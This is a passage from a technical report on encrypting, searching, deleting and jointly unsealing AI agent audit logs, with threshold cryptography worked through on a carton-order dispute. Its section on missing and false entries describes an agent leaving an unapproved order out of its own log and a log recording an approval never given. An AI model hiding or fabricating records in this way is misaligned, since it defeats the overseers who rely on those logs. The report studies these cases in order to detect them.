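With one key for the whole day, decrypting the records for the carton dispute would expose 997 unrelated payloads. A key per epoch reduces this to 97, and a key per event to none. Disclosure can also be limited to single values within an event. *Mandato* (2026), a system for enforcing signed limits on what agents may do, replaces sensitive argument values in its log with hashes. Someone can later reveal the quantity in an order, and prove that it is the original, without revealing the delivery address. This only works if somebody has kept the original value, because nobody can recover it from the hash.

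A thousand fine keys of 32 bytes each take up only 32 kilobytes. They become inconvenient when an investigator legitimately needs a long stretch of the record, because the key holder has to approve and send hundreds of keys. A tree of keys can help, because each key can be used to derive all the keys below it. In a tree that branches in two at each level, five keys can open events 401 to 500 and nothing else. *Time-Scoped Searching of Encrypted Audit Logs* (Davis, Monrose and Reiter, 2004) credits Kelsey and Schneier with an early version of such a tree from 1999. However, the tree has the Flight Recorder's weakness at every level, since a key near the top opens a large part of the record.

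A separate key for each event is probably the best choice for the manufacturer. Most disputes concern a few events, and when a request covers many, the key holder can decide on it as a whole and then send the keys automatically.

### Deleting payloads by destroying keys

To delete a payload, an operator has to find every copy, including those in backups. If all the copies are encrypted with the same key, the operator can destroy the key instead, which makes them all unreadable. The event record and its hash can remain, so the chain still shows that the event took place.

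The term for this, crypto-erasure, also covers the weaker practice of deleting the encrypted data but keeping the key. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks whether an agent's tool calls are authorized and logs each decision. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the encrypted payloads from its database but leaves the rows in place. The hash chain still verifies because it covers hashes of the content rather than the encrypted text. But the gateway keeps the master key, so anyone with that key could still read an old backup. The key is on the gateway itself, and Kodathala accepts that an attacker who fully controls the gateway defeats the design.

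Derived keys are harder to destroy permanently. Suppose the manufacturer must delete event 600, which contains two colleagues' messages. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that destroying the event key achieves nothing, because anyone with the epoch key can compute it again. The manufacturer would have to save the event keys for the other 99 payloads in the sixth epoch separately, then destroy the epoch key. By the same logic, it would also have to replace the master secret, which can regenerate the epoch key. With random keys, it would only have to destroy every copy of one wrapped key, which is easier if it keeps the wrapped keys in one place, outside the ordinary backups.

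The manufacturer should destroy the secret random number that it mixed into the payload before hashing, as well as the key. Otherwise, someone who has the number could still guess a short payload and check the guess against its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying the key satisfies European data protection law. Whether it does may depend on the country, the retention policy and what the remaining metadata reveals.

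Destroying a key is also a quick way to destroy evidence. An operator could hide its agent's mistake by deleting a 32-byte key and calling it routine privacy practice, so anyone whose conduct the payloads might reveal should not be able to destroy keys.

### Finding the right events while they are sealed

The auditor knew that the dispute depended on events 412, 415 and 418. Usually an investigator has to find the relevant events first, but ordinary search doesn't work on encrypted text. Decrypting everything to search it would defeat the purpose of the seal.

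The simplest solution is to leave some fields readable. *SecLaaS* (2013), a design for logs of cloud network traffic, encrypts the destination and the user's identity under a public key belonging to investigating agencies, but leaves the source address and time readable so the cloud company can search by them. At the manufacturer, the tool name and the time would narrow the search to the orders placed that day. But the more fields the manufacturer leaves readable, the more the event records reveal by themselves, as with the late-night sessions that pointed to a merger.

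Waters, Balfanz and colleagues (2004), in *Building an Encrypted and Searchable Audit Log*, found a way to search by keyword while hiding the keywords too. They used identity-based encryption, in which any piece of text, such as "cartons", can serve as a public key. A trusted escrow agent holds a master secret and can compute the private key for any word. A search then works as follows:

1. When the recorder writes event 412, it encrypts the payload with a fresh key. It picks out keywords such as "cartons" and the supplier's name, and makes a tag for each one by encrypting a fixed marker and the fresh key, with the keyword as the public key.
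2. An investigator asks the escrow agent for permission to search for "cartons". If the escrow agent agrees, it issues the private key for that word.
3. The investigator tries this private key on every tag in the log. If the marker appears, the event matches, and the rest of the tag is the key to the payload.

The recorder holds no secret that an intruder could use to read or search past entries, and the tags don't reveal which words they stand for. On a 2.8 GHz computer of the time, encrypting a tag took 180 milliseconds for a new keyword and 5 for one the recorder had used before, while searching took 81 milliseconds per entry. The carton dispute arose seven weeks, or 35 working days, after the order, so searching all 35,000 events since then would have taken about 47 minutes. Modern computers should be considerably faster.

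The investigator can also open every match, which is a larger problem. A search for the supplier's name would unseal years of correspondence, and the same private key would work on future events too. Waters and colleagues describe a variant that separates searching from reading. The tags contain only the marker, and the escrow agent must release the key to each matching payload separately. The investigator could then learn that 40 events mention the supplier and ask to open three of them.

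Davis and colleagues limit searches by time as well. The recorder closes each period with a special entry that only that period's time key can open, and the investigator gets time keys only for the periods under investigation. Each entry also contains an encrypted pointer to the previous entry with the same keyword, so the investigator can jump from match to match instead of trying every tag. In tests on simulated logs of 30,000 entries, a search for a word in fewer than 1% of them needed about one-fortieth as many slow decryptions as an indexed version of the 2004 design.

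All these methods can find an entry only by the keywords that the recorder assigned when it wrote the entry. If the quotation listed the cartons as "boxes", a search for "cartons" would miss it. The manufacturer should therefore tag events with order and supplier numbers, which vary less than ordinary words.

### Time-locked release

Identity-based encryption can also use a date as the public key. Davis and colleagues mention the HP Time Vault, a 2003 service that worked this way. People encrypted a document under the date they wanted it to become readable. Each day a server published the private key for that date, so nobody had to request or approve access.

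A time lock suits information that becomes harmless on a known date, such as bids in a tender that has closed. It suits incidents badly because their timing is unpredictable. The carton dispute began 49 days after the order. A 90-day lock would have made both sides wait another 41 days for the evidence. A 30-day lock would have opened all 1,000 payloads almost three weeks before anyone complained, and it would also have opened the payloads from every day on which nothing went wrong. Once the key is public, nobody can take it back. The lock also depends on trusting whoever runs the server, because they can compute a future date's key early.

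A long time lock could still be useful as a backstop. If the manufacturer refused to unseal event 418, the supplier would at least know that the payload would open in, say, five years. But that would also expose anything in it that was still sensitive by then.

### Missing and false entries

In the carton case, every hash could match even if the record omitted a second order that the agent placed. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures and hash chains cannot rule this out when the operator and its agent write all the records. Suppose every order in the record has a manager's approval. The agent may have placed only those orders, or it may have placed one more without approval and left it out. The record is identical in both cases and every signature verifies, so no test that reads only this record can tell them apart. *Mandato* claims that auditors can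 verify "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator, but by Zhao's argument this can hold only for entries that reached the log.

Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers omitted or fabricated 28 entries in an agent's log. A hash chain maintained by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. For the manufacturer, a gateway that every order has to pass through could keep the outside log. If the gateway shows four orders and the agent's record shows three, the record is missing an order, even if its hashes all verify.

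An operator can also check the record against a list of what it should contain. If every order requires a quotation, an approval and a confirmation, then 40 orders should produce 120 records, and if the operator finds only 117, three are missing. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a similar matching rate, here 117/120 or 97.5%, but warns that even 100% doesn't prove completeness. An order that appears nowhere adds nothing to the list of expected records, so its absence doesn't lower the rate.

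Two incomplete logs can sometimes be used to estimate how many actions are missing from both. Suppose the agent's record shows 90 orders and the warehouse's delivery log shows 80, with 72 appearing in both. The delivery log contains 72 of the agent's 90 recorded orders, or 80%. If it contains 80% of all orders, the true total is 80/0.8 = 100. The two logs together contain 90 + 80 − 72 = 98 different orders, so about two are missing from both.

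In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested a method based on this idea by replaying agents' sessions while parts of the logging system repeatedly failed. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of integrity problems, and if they count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the 90% standard set in advance. The method assumes that the logs miss actions independently. In simulated outages that removed 12 consecutive actions, the basic interval contained the true number only 56% of the time, and nothing in the output revealed the problem. Even with a good estimate, the manufacturer would know only that about two orders are missing, not which ones or what they were for.

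An entry can also be false from the start. Schneier and Kelsey note that once attackers control the logging machine, they can make it write whatever they want, and encryption seals the false entry as securely as a true one. Event 415 might record an approval that the manager never gave. Zhao describes a similar hypothetical case, where an agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation of an email but the separate server that issued permissions had no approval for it. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approval carry a cryptographic signature tying the approver to the specific action. The agent would find it hard to forge the manager's signature on "5,000 cartons", but the signature would not show that the manager had read the number.

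Under Figuera's scheme, the supplier's system would sign a receipt containing a hash of the order it received. If the manufacturer's record includes a hash of the order as sent, in the same format, the two sides can compare the hashes without unsealing anything. If the hashes match, both sides have the same order on record, and neither can plausibly claim a different quantity later. The supplier would have to agree to issue such receipts, and no service issued them when Figuera published the design in May 2026.

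## Splitting the key among several holders

If a lawyer holds the manufacturer's only private key, the lawyer can read every payload, and so can anyone who breaks into the lawyer's safe. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by requiring several people to take part in each unsealing, either through a rule about who must be present or by dividing the key among them.

### Two people and one key

Dual control requires two people to act together to open a record. In its simplest form, the private key is kept in a safe, in a room that opens only when two people show their badges, so neither can reach the key alone. But once they are inside, either of them might copy the key and could then open records without the other.

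A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it internally. Because the key never has to leave the device, it is much harder to copy. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira describe in *REACTIVE* how Estonia used an HSM for internet voting. The device held the single key to all the ballots and decrypted them once enough election officials had inserted their "cryptosticks". At the manufacturer, an HSM could unwrap the key to event 418 once two of three officers inserted their cards.

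But the whole key is still in one place. Benaloh and colleagues point out that secrecy fails if someone extracts the key or gets the device to decrypt something it shouldn't. If the device breaks, the key may be lost, and a backup can be stolen just as easily as a spare copy of the lawyer's key. The number of cards is also a setting, so the protection depends on who can change it. An HSM is probably good enough against curious staff, but the supplier has little reason to trust a device that belongs to the manufacturer.

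### Shamir's secret sharing

Cutting a key into pieces is a poor way to divide it. If two people each know two digits of a four-digit PIN, either can find the rest in at most 100 guesses, instead of the 10,000 a stranger might need. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method of splitting a key so that a single share reveals nothing about it.

The scheme relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through any single point. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each key holder gets one other point on the line. The arithmetic is modular, so numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. In this example they wrap round at 17, so 17 becomes 0 and 19 becomes 2.

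Suppose the secret is 7 and the software picks a random slope of 3. The line is f(x) = 7 + 3x, and the three holders receive:

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13
- f(3) = 16

The first and third holders can recover the secret together. Their points are 2 apart horizontally and 6 apart vertically, so the slope is 3, and going back one step from 10 gives 7. Software does the same thing by multiplying each share by a weight that depends only on which holders take part. For holders 1 and 3 the weights are 3/(3 − 1) and 1/(1 − 3). Dividing by 2 is the same here as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which wraps round to 1. The weights are therefore 10 and 8:

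10 × 10 + 8 × 16 = 228 = 13 × 17 + 7, which wraps round to 7.

The first holder knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, or 12 with a slope of 15. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so even unlimited computing power would not help the holder find the secret.

To require three holders instead of two, the software uses a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine. In general, a threshold of t needs a polynomial of degree t − 1. For a real key, the numbers wrap round at a prime with 77 or more digits.

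### Why the holders should not rebuild the key

If the holders used Shamir's method alone to open event 418, two of them would send their shares to one computer, which would reconstruct the private key. After that single legitimate unsealing, whoever controls the computer could open every other payload, including future ones. The holders could ask for the key to be deleted but couldn't check that it had been.

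A holder could also send a false share. If holder 3 sent 15 instead of 16, the calculation would give 100 + 120 = 220, which wraps round to 16. The investigator would find that 16 doesn't work as the key but couldn't tell which holder had sent the wrong number.

### Threshold decryption

In threshold decryption, the holders use their shares without bringing them together. ElGamal encryption, a public-key method from the 1980s, suits this well because it raises numbers to secret powers. In a toy version where the numbers wrap round at 103, the powers of 8 repeat every 17 steps, so the exponents wrap round at 17, just as the shares do.

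1. The private key is 7, and the public key is 8^7 = 72. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can feasibly work back from the public key to the private one.
2. To wrap the fresh key for event 418, the recorder picks a random number, here 2. It computes c = 8^2 = 64 and a mask, 72^2 = 34. It locks the fresh key with the mask, stores c beside it, and erases the random number and the mask.
3. Anyone who can compute c^7 gets the mask back, because 64^7 is also 34. Holder 1 computes 64^10 = 100 and holder 3 computes 64^16 = 66, and they send these partial results to the investigator.
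4. The investigator combines them using the weights from before: 100^10 × 66^8 = 34. This is the mask, which unlocks the fresh key.

The exponents in step 4 add up to 228, which wraps round to 7, but no computer has held the 7 itself. The partial results are also useless for other events. The recorder picked a different random number for event 600, so that event has a different c.

Each holder also sends a proof that the partial result is correct. When the holders set up the system, each publishes v = g^s, where s is the holder's share and g is the base, here 8. To show that a partial result d really is c^s with the same s, the holder picks a random number w and publishes g^w and c^w. The holder then receives an unpredictable challenge e and answers with z = w + e × s. Anyone can check two equations:

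g^z = g^w × v^e

c^z = c^w × d^e

A holder who used a different exponent for d could pass both checks only by guessing the challenge e in advance. The random w keeps z from revealing the share. In practice a hash function usually supplies the challenge, so the holder can send everything in one message. The investigator can then discard a bad partial result, identify who sent it and ask another holder.

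The proof doesn't show that the number a holder decrypted came from the permitted event. Suppose an investigator has permission to open only event 418. They could take the c from event 600, multiply it by 8^u for a random u, and submit the result as if it belonged to event 418. The holders would return correct partial results for the altered number. The investigator could then combine these and divide by 72^u to get the mask for event 600. To prevent this, the recorder can include c in the signed event record, so that each holder can check that the number comes from event 418.

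Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) proved that the 1989 threshold version of ElGamal is secure under a standard assumption, but only against attackers who cannot submit altered ciphertexts. They also describe two general methods for adding protection against attackers who can. They found that researchers had used different definitions of security for threshold encryption, and they constructed an artificial scheme that meets one strong definition but fails a more basic one. If a vendor calls a product "provably secure", a buyer should therefore ask which attacks the proof covers.

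Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder is harder to adapt because it derives every event key from one master secret by hashing. The holders would have to compute a hash jointly without revealing their inputs. They could do this, but it would take much more computation and communication than jointly raising a number to a power. Random keys wrapped under a public key avoid the problem, which is another reason for the manufacturer to prefer them.

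### Creating the key jointly

If one machine creates the private key and hands out the shares, that machine has held the whole key, and its owner may know it too. The holders can avoid this by creating the key together. In the simplest method, each holder picks a secret number and publishes 8 to that power. Multiplying the published numbers gives the joint public key. If the secret numbers are 4, 9 and 11, the private key is their sum, 24, which wraps round to 7, but nobody adds them up. Helios, an online voting system, uses this method. According to Benaloh and colleagues, it takes about a dozen lines of Python, so an expert can review the code during the key-generation ceremony. The method requires every holder to take part in every decryption.

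Each holder also splits their own number using Shamir's method and privately sends one piece to each of the others, so that any two of the three can decrypt. All the numbers in the table wrap around to 0 at 17.

| | Line | Piece for holder 1 | Piece for holder 2 | Piece for holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | 4 + x | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Holder 2 | 9 + 5x | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Holder 3 | 11 + 14x | 8 | 5 | 2 |
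| Sum | 7 + 3x | 10 | 13 | 16 |

Each holder adds up one column and ends with the same share as before, but nobody has seen the 7 or the line it lies on. The extra steps require the holders to all be present at once or return for several rounds, and they make the software too long to review comfortably during the ceremony.

The last holder to publish, say Holder 3, could cheat by waiting for the other two public numbers, choosing a private key, and publishing whatever number makes the product match it. Holder 3 could then decrypt everything alone. The usual defense is to make every holder prove that they know the secret behind their published number, which Holder 3 would not know. Benaloh and colleagues found that a published election protocol lacked such a proof and was insecure when most of the holders were dishonest. They also showed that the version used by Belenios, a voting system whose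 specification cites that protocol, is secure because it adds its own proof.

The holders also have to check that the recorder uses the key they made. Otherwise, they might not discover a substituted key until the first unsealing fails. The key holders in an election at UCLouvain, a Belgian university, compared the published public keys with their own copies.

### Refreshing shares and replacing a holder

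A thief who needs two shares might steal one this year and another next year. The holders can defend against this by refreshing their shares from time to time. They jointly create a random line that passes through 0, such as 5x, and each adds the new point to the old share. In the example the shares change from 10, 13 and 16 to 15, 6 and 14, again wrapping round at 17. The secret is still 7:

10 × 15 + 8 × 14 = 262 = 15 × 17 + 7.

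If the thief has the first holder's old share and the third holder's new one, the result is 10 × 10 + 8 × 14 = 212, which wraps round to 8, the wrong key. The public key stays the same, so the recorder can continue as before and nobody has to re-encrypt old payloads. But the holders must erase their old shares, including backups, because any two shares from the same period still reveal the key.

Refreshing also lets the group replace a holder who leaves. The others refresh their shares without the departing holder, whose old share no longer fits theirs. They then jointly compute a point on the new line for the successor. In the example, the new line is 7 + 8x, so a fourth holder would receive 7 + 32 = 39, which wraps round to 5. The holders mask their contributions so that the newcomer learns only the new share. Benaloh and colleagues describe these steps for holders that are secure hardware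 devices, but the steps would also work for people.

### How many holders to have and how many to require

A higher threshold t makes it harder for dishonest holders to open payloads, but also makes it more likely that the honest ones can't. If there are n holders and each is independently available with probability p, the chance that at least t are available is:

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from t to n

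Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k holders from n. The same formula gives the chance of a corrupt quorum if p stands for the probability that a holder is willing to misuse a share or has lost control of it. The table uses invented probabilities of 0.9 that each holder can be reached and 0.05 that each holder is corrupt.

| Arrangement | Enough holders reachable | Corrupt quorum |
|---|---|---|
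| One holder | 90% | 5% |
| 3-of-3 | 72.9% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| 4-of-7 | 99.7% | 0.02% |

3-of-5 is better than 2-of-3 on both measures, and 4-of-7 is better still. But each additional holder needs training, equipment and a secure place for the share, and joint key generation with seven people is tedious. 3-of-5 is probably sensible for the manufacturer, or 2-of-3 if it can't find five suitable holders.

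Losing a share is more serious than being unable to reach its holder, who may respond later, because the loss is permanent. Suppose each holder independently has a 2% chance of losing their share in a given year. In a 3-of-3 arrangement, a single loss makes the key unrecoverable, and the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 5.9%. In a 2-of-3 arrangement, the key becomes unrecoverable only if at least two shares are lost, and the chance of that is about 0.12%.

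Any t holders can open a payload, and any n − t + 1 can block it by refusing to take part. Blocking takes two holders in a 2-of-3 arrangement but only one in a 3-of-3 arrangement. If the manufacturer held a share in a 3-of-3 arrangement, it could keep event 418 closed forever.

### The 2025 election at the International Association for Cryptologic Research

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) lost the result of its 2025 election because of a 3-of-3 arrangement. It held the election on Helios, with the three members of the election committee as trustees. Each had a private key, and decrypting the result required all three keys. The IACR (2025) explained that this prevented any two trustees from colluding to read individual votes or determine the outcome.

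One trustee irretrievably lost a private key, a loss the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The other two submitted their parts of the decryption, but these were useless without the third. The association voided the election and reran it with the same candidates from 21 November to 20 December 2025. It promised to adopt a 2-of-3 arrangement and to give the trustees a clear written procedure to follow before and during the election. One trustee resigned, and the association named a successor.

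On the table's figures, the association accepted an increase of about 58 times in the chance of a corrupt quorum, from 0.01% to 0.7%, to avoid another such loss. That seems reasonable for an election, and the argument is stronger for agent records. The association could hold the vote again, but the manufacturer couldn't recover the original evidence by having its agent repeat the carton order.

Benaloh and colleagues had already warned that losing any one key in such a system makes counting impossible. They also described a simple remedy, in which three trustees sit around a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two of them then have all three keys.

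### Holders who are not independent

The figures in the table assume that one holder's corruption makes another's no more likely. If all five holders work for the manufacturer, this is plainly false. Suppose there is a 1% chance that its management orders all of them to open rival suppliers' quotations, and that they obey. The chance of a corrupt quorum in a 3-of-5 arrangement rises from 0.12% to:

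0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 = 0.011, or about 1.1%.

Adding more employees as holders can't bring it below 1%. The same applies to availability, because one fire or network outage at the office could make all of them unreachable. People who answer to different organizations therefore need to hold the shares, and the manufacturer has to choose those organizations and decide what rules they follow.

Shared software can also make key holders less independent. Swiss Post, which runs an internet voting system for the Swiss cantons, uses a different operating system on each of four of its key-generating machines, so that a flaw in one is less likely to expose every key. But Benaloh and colleagues note that the expert teams in charge all seem to work under Swiss Post's authority. The cantons hold further keys, which may provide more real independence.

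In Franklin County, Idaho, ordinary citizens acted as trustees for an election in 2022. Their devices required their fingerprints, but the election administrator supplied the devices and software and kept the devices in a safe, along with copies of the keys on thumb drives. The administrator kept copies because people tend to blame the organizer if a volunteer loses a key. The manufacturer's IT department would face the same temptation to keep a spare set of shares, which would defeat the purpose of splitting the key.

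Benaloh and colleagues doubt that most trustees add much protection, since they tend to do what they are told. They suggest replacing them with secure hardware from several vendors, which would generate the key jointly and publish a signed statement of every decryption. The hardware would still decrypt whatever the administrator submitted, but the administrator would find it hard to do this in secret. Such devices have had many security flaws. For agent records, the manufacturer could give each human holder a device that keeps a signed list of what it has decrypted.

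### Collusion by a quorum

If enough holders collude, they can open every payload without the manufacturer's knowledge. They don't need to submit a request or use the manufacturer's software, so no entry appears in the access log. In the original example, holders 1 and 3 can work out that the secret is 7 and sell it to a rival supplier.

The key wouldn't reveal who sold it. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, call the sale a risk-free profit for the sellers. They add that in common schemes a quorum can also work out the other holders' shares and frame them. Holders 1 and 3 know the line, so they know that holder 2's share is 13 and could sell that too. Mangipudi, Lu and Kate (2021), in *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow*, raise the same problem for services that hold information until a stated condition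 is met, because the agents running the service can collude to unlock selected messages early, undetected.

The buyer also needs a copy of the encrypted payloads, so the manufacturer has a good reason to keep restricting access to the encrypted store, even though nobody can read it without the key.

Traceable schemes try to identify the sellers. They assume that the colluders sell a decoder, a program that decrypts payloads, and that a whistleblower gets hold of a copy. One method, which Canard, Papon and Phan (2026), in *Lattice-based Threshold Traitor Tracing with Public Traceability*, build on, works roughly as follows:

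1. Each holder receives a long series of keys. At each position in the series there are several versions, say A and B, and each holder has only one of them. Holder 1 might have A, A, B and so on, while holder 2 has B, A, A.
2. A normal ciphertext contains a part for each version, so every holder can help to decrypt it.
3. The tracer gives the decoder ciphertexts in which one part is random nonsense. If the decoder stops working when the A part is nonsense, at least one of the colluders had version A at that position.
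4. The tracer repeats this for every position and compares the resulting series with the holders' own. The code behind the series ensures, with very high probability, that the closest match leads to one of the colluders and not to an innocent holder.

Some schemes require a secret tracing key. Canard and colleagues object that whoever holds the key becomes a single point of failure in a system designed to avoid one. Their own scheme lets anyone do the tracing and is designed to resist quantum computers.

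Colluders can escape by keeping the decoder to themselves and offering decryption as an anonymous service, which they can shut down if they notice a strange ciphertext. Boneh and colleagues acknowledge this but think some buyers would dislike such a service, because the colluders would see the contents first and could exploit them. Their argument makes sense for a sealed-bid auction, where the holders might use the bids themselves, but it is less convincing for agent records, because a supplier who wants a rival's prices might not care that the holders have seen them too.

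Research on secret sharing, the underlying technique, gives further reasons for caution. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) showed that colluders can easily build programs that defeat the tracing guarantees of all earlier traceable schemes, and proposed stronger schemes. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proved an impossibility result for tracing when such programs remember earlier queries.

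Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) try to make colluders distrust each other instead. In their "secret sharing with snitching", reconstructing the secret illegally gives a colluder evidence against the others to present to a judge. Each colluder must worry that another will report first, as in the prisoner's dilemma. This should discourage strangers from colluding, but probably not close colleagues. For now, the manufacturer would probably benefit more from choosing holders with different interests and a reputation to lose than from using any of these schemes.

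### NIST's work on threshold schemes

No standard from NIST, the US standards agency, yet specifies which threshold scheme the manufacturer should use. In January 2026 the agency published the final version of its call for submissions, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), which aims to gather public reference material. After public analysis, NIST will write a report that may recommend further steps.

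Teams first have to submit a preview and give a talk about it. NIST (2026) lists 60 previews from three rounds, the last of which ended in October. Most cover signatures or general tools, and only seven list public-key encryption, the category that includes threshold decryption, as a subject. Teams then submit full packages, with a specification, open-source code and test results. NIST said it would confirm the deadlines for these only after the third round, so a standard for threshold decryption is unlikely soon.

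The manufacturer needn't wait for one, since election software has used threshold ElGamal for years. A large quantum computer could break ElGamal, though, and an attacker could copy encrypted payloads now and decrypt them once such a machine exists. This risk matters more for medical or personnel files than for a price list that is out of date within a year. Several of the previews propose threshold encryption based on lattices, a kind of mathematics that researchers expect to resist quantum computers. These schemes need more care. Canard and colleagues explain that a partial result in a simple lattice scheme can leak information about the holder's share, so each holder has to add random noise to hide it.

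### Drills for key holders

A holder may lose a share without noticing for years, because nobody asks for it until there is an incident. The manufacturer can find out sooner by running drills. It encrypts a harmless test payload with the real public key and asks every holder, not just the t it needs, for a partial result. The proofs show whether each share still works, and the key stays split throughout. If a share is missing, the other holders can create a replacement before anyone loses a second one.

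Suppose again that each holder in a 2-of-3 arrangement has a 2% chance per year of losing their share. Without drills, the chance of losing at least two shares, and therefore the key, within five years is about 2.6%. If the manufacturer runs a drill once a year to check the shares and replace any that are lost, the chance falls to about 0.6%. With quarterly drills, it falls to about 0.15%.

The holders should run the first drill before the recorder encrypts any real payloads, so that they can start again if something is wrong. Later drills should cover harder situations, such as a holder who is traveling, a broken device or a refresh that one person misses. The manufacturer should also time each drill from the first message to the opened payload, because two holders who take three days to reply won't be much help when an agent is placing wrong orders overnight.

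A drill can also test whether the holders refuse bad requests. Benaloh and colleagues doubt that anyone would notice if an election authority simply asked for additional decryptions. Someone outside the group could occasionally send a request with the wrong case number, or one for event 418 that contains the c from event 600. The payload should again be harmless, in case the holders approve the request. A holder who approves it needs more training or better software, and if a quorum does so, the split key gives the people in the record very little protection.

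## Who may authorize an unsealing

Key holders can reject a bad request only if they know what makes a request valid and who has the right to approve it. A split key can only enforce the approver's decision. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers make an agent's logs available to incident investigators on request. Someone must then decide who counts as an investigator and how much they may see. If no one else decides, the operator will, even though its own agent may have caused the incident.

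### The operator's conflict of interest

If the manufacturer decides alone, it can unseal event 418 when it expects the record to favor it and otherwise refuse, saying it must protect rival suppliers' prices. That reason might be genuine, so the supplier can't infer much from a refusal.

Suppose the record favors the manufacturer in 50 of 100 such disputes. The manufacturer always refuses to unseal an unfavorable record, and it refuses to unseal 40% of favorable ones because of real confidentiality concerns. It then refuses 50 + 20 = 70 times. A court or arbitrator who treated every refusal as an admission would be wrong in the 20 cases where the record supported the manufacturer, or 29% of refusals.

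The same conflict can lead an operator to open too much. To blame the manager who approved the order, the head of purchasing might read months of the manager's messages looking for other mistakes. An authorizer therefore has to be able to require an unsealing that the operator opposes and to refuse one that the operator requests.

### From trigger to appeal

The procedure should start with a trigger that the operator has written down in advance and can't easily deny. The manufacturer's list might include a trading partner's written claim for more than €1,000, an injury, a suspected break-in, and an action outside the agent's permissions. A trigger should allow someone to request access but shouldn't open payloads automatically, because a rival supplier could then invent a dispute to see the prices in them. It should also immediately stop the deletion of the events in question, so that they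 don't disappear while people argue about access.

The requester then writes down a question that the payloads can answer. "How many cartons did the manager approve?" is such a question, while "what went wrong with purchasing?" could justify reading almost anything. The authorizer needs to consider four things:

1. whether a listed trigger has occurred
2. whether these payloads would probably answer the question
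3. whether something less revealing, such as the event records or the supplier's own papers, would answer it as well
4. whether the dispute is serious enough to justify what the payloads would expose about other people.

Requests often fail because they don't show necessity or proportionality. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees surveillance by British public authorities, and its staff decide on most requests for communications data, which show who contacted whom and when but generally not what they said. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists 46,185 reasons for sending such requests back. The most common was failure to show necessity (8,320), followed by proportionality (5,710) and problems with dates or times (4,752).

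An approval should specify the events, the tiers and the period it covers. IPCO and MI5, Britain's domestic security service, disagreed about the period for data that US companies held. Ordinary interception covers future messages for up to six months, but some of these companies could return messages going back several years. MI5 argued that the judges needed to consider only whom it was targeting, but IPCO required MI5 and other authorities to state the period of any stored data they wanted.

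People whose information is in the payloads should normally receive notice before anyone opens them, so that they can object. Notice can come later if it might lead someone to tamper with evidence. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach to real-time surveillance in 2020, holding that authorities must inform the people concerned as soon as doing so no longer jeopardizes the authorities' work. At the manufacturer, the manager who approved the order can receive notice immediately, because the published hashes would expose any later change to event 415.

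Afterwards, readers have to return or destroy their copies, and somebody has to know how many there were. Even specialists in secrecy find this hard. Martin (2026) reports in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, could not trace thousands of USB sticks, hard drives and other portable media, some of which may contain data obtained under surveillance powers. To avoid having copies to track, the manufacturer could have the auditor read the payloads on a supervised machine and take away only the answers.

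Either side should be able to appeal. An appeal against approval should delay the release of the keys, because nobody can undo a wrongful opening. If the request was refused, an appeal should only keep the deletion on hold, since the appeal body can still open the payload later as long as it has been preserved. The manufacturer might allow one working day for sending notice, two for objections, two for the decision and two for an appeal, or seven in all.

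### A request for events 412, 415 and 418

In the carton case, the request could fit on one page. The dates and the request number are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | No. 7, received Tuesday 20 October 2026 |
| Requester | The supplier's finance director |
| Trigger | Written claim for payment for 5,000 cartons; the manufacturer says it wanted 500 |
| Question | How many cartons did the supplier quote for, the manager approve and the agent order? |
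| Payloads | Event 412 (quotation), event 415 (approval) and event 418 (order), all from 1 September 2026 |
| Tiers | Tool arguments, messages and documents. Reasoning text for event 418 only, and only if the approved and ordered quantities differ |
| Why these events | The manufacturer's security analyst found them from the tool names, times and supplier number in the event records, which contain no quantities |
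| Other evidence tried | The supplier's copies of the quotation and order. The manufacturer disputes that they match its own |
| People affected | The manager; any rival supplier that the reasoning text mentions |
| Reader | One named outside auditor, for four hours, on a machine that blocks copying |
| Results to both sides | The three quantities, any minimum quantity in the quotation, and whether the hashes match |
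| Copies | None for the parties. The authorizer keeps one sealed copy until the dispute ends |
| Not requested | The day's other 997 events and all other days |
| Timing | Decision by 27 October; opening no earlier than 29 October |

The supplier makes the request but doesn't read the payloads, so it can't use the dispute to learn about its rivals. The condition on the reasoning text also limits what is opened. If the manager approved 5,000 and the agent ordered 5,000, nobody needs to know why the agent chose that number, so its notes on competing offers can stay closed.

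If the authorizer agrees, it signs a decision that lists the three events and the hashes of their event records. The key holders check each decryption request against this list. They don't have to judge the merits of the dispute, so they can act quickly.

### Five possible authorizers

The table compares five authorizers for a dispute like this one. The times are rough estimates.

| Authorizer | Speed | Independence | Expertise | Exposure to pressure |
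|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | Hours | None when its own conduct is in question | Knows the agent and the business best | Managers' careers and the company's liability |
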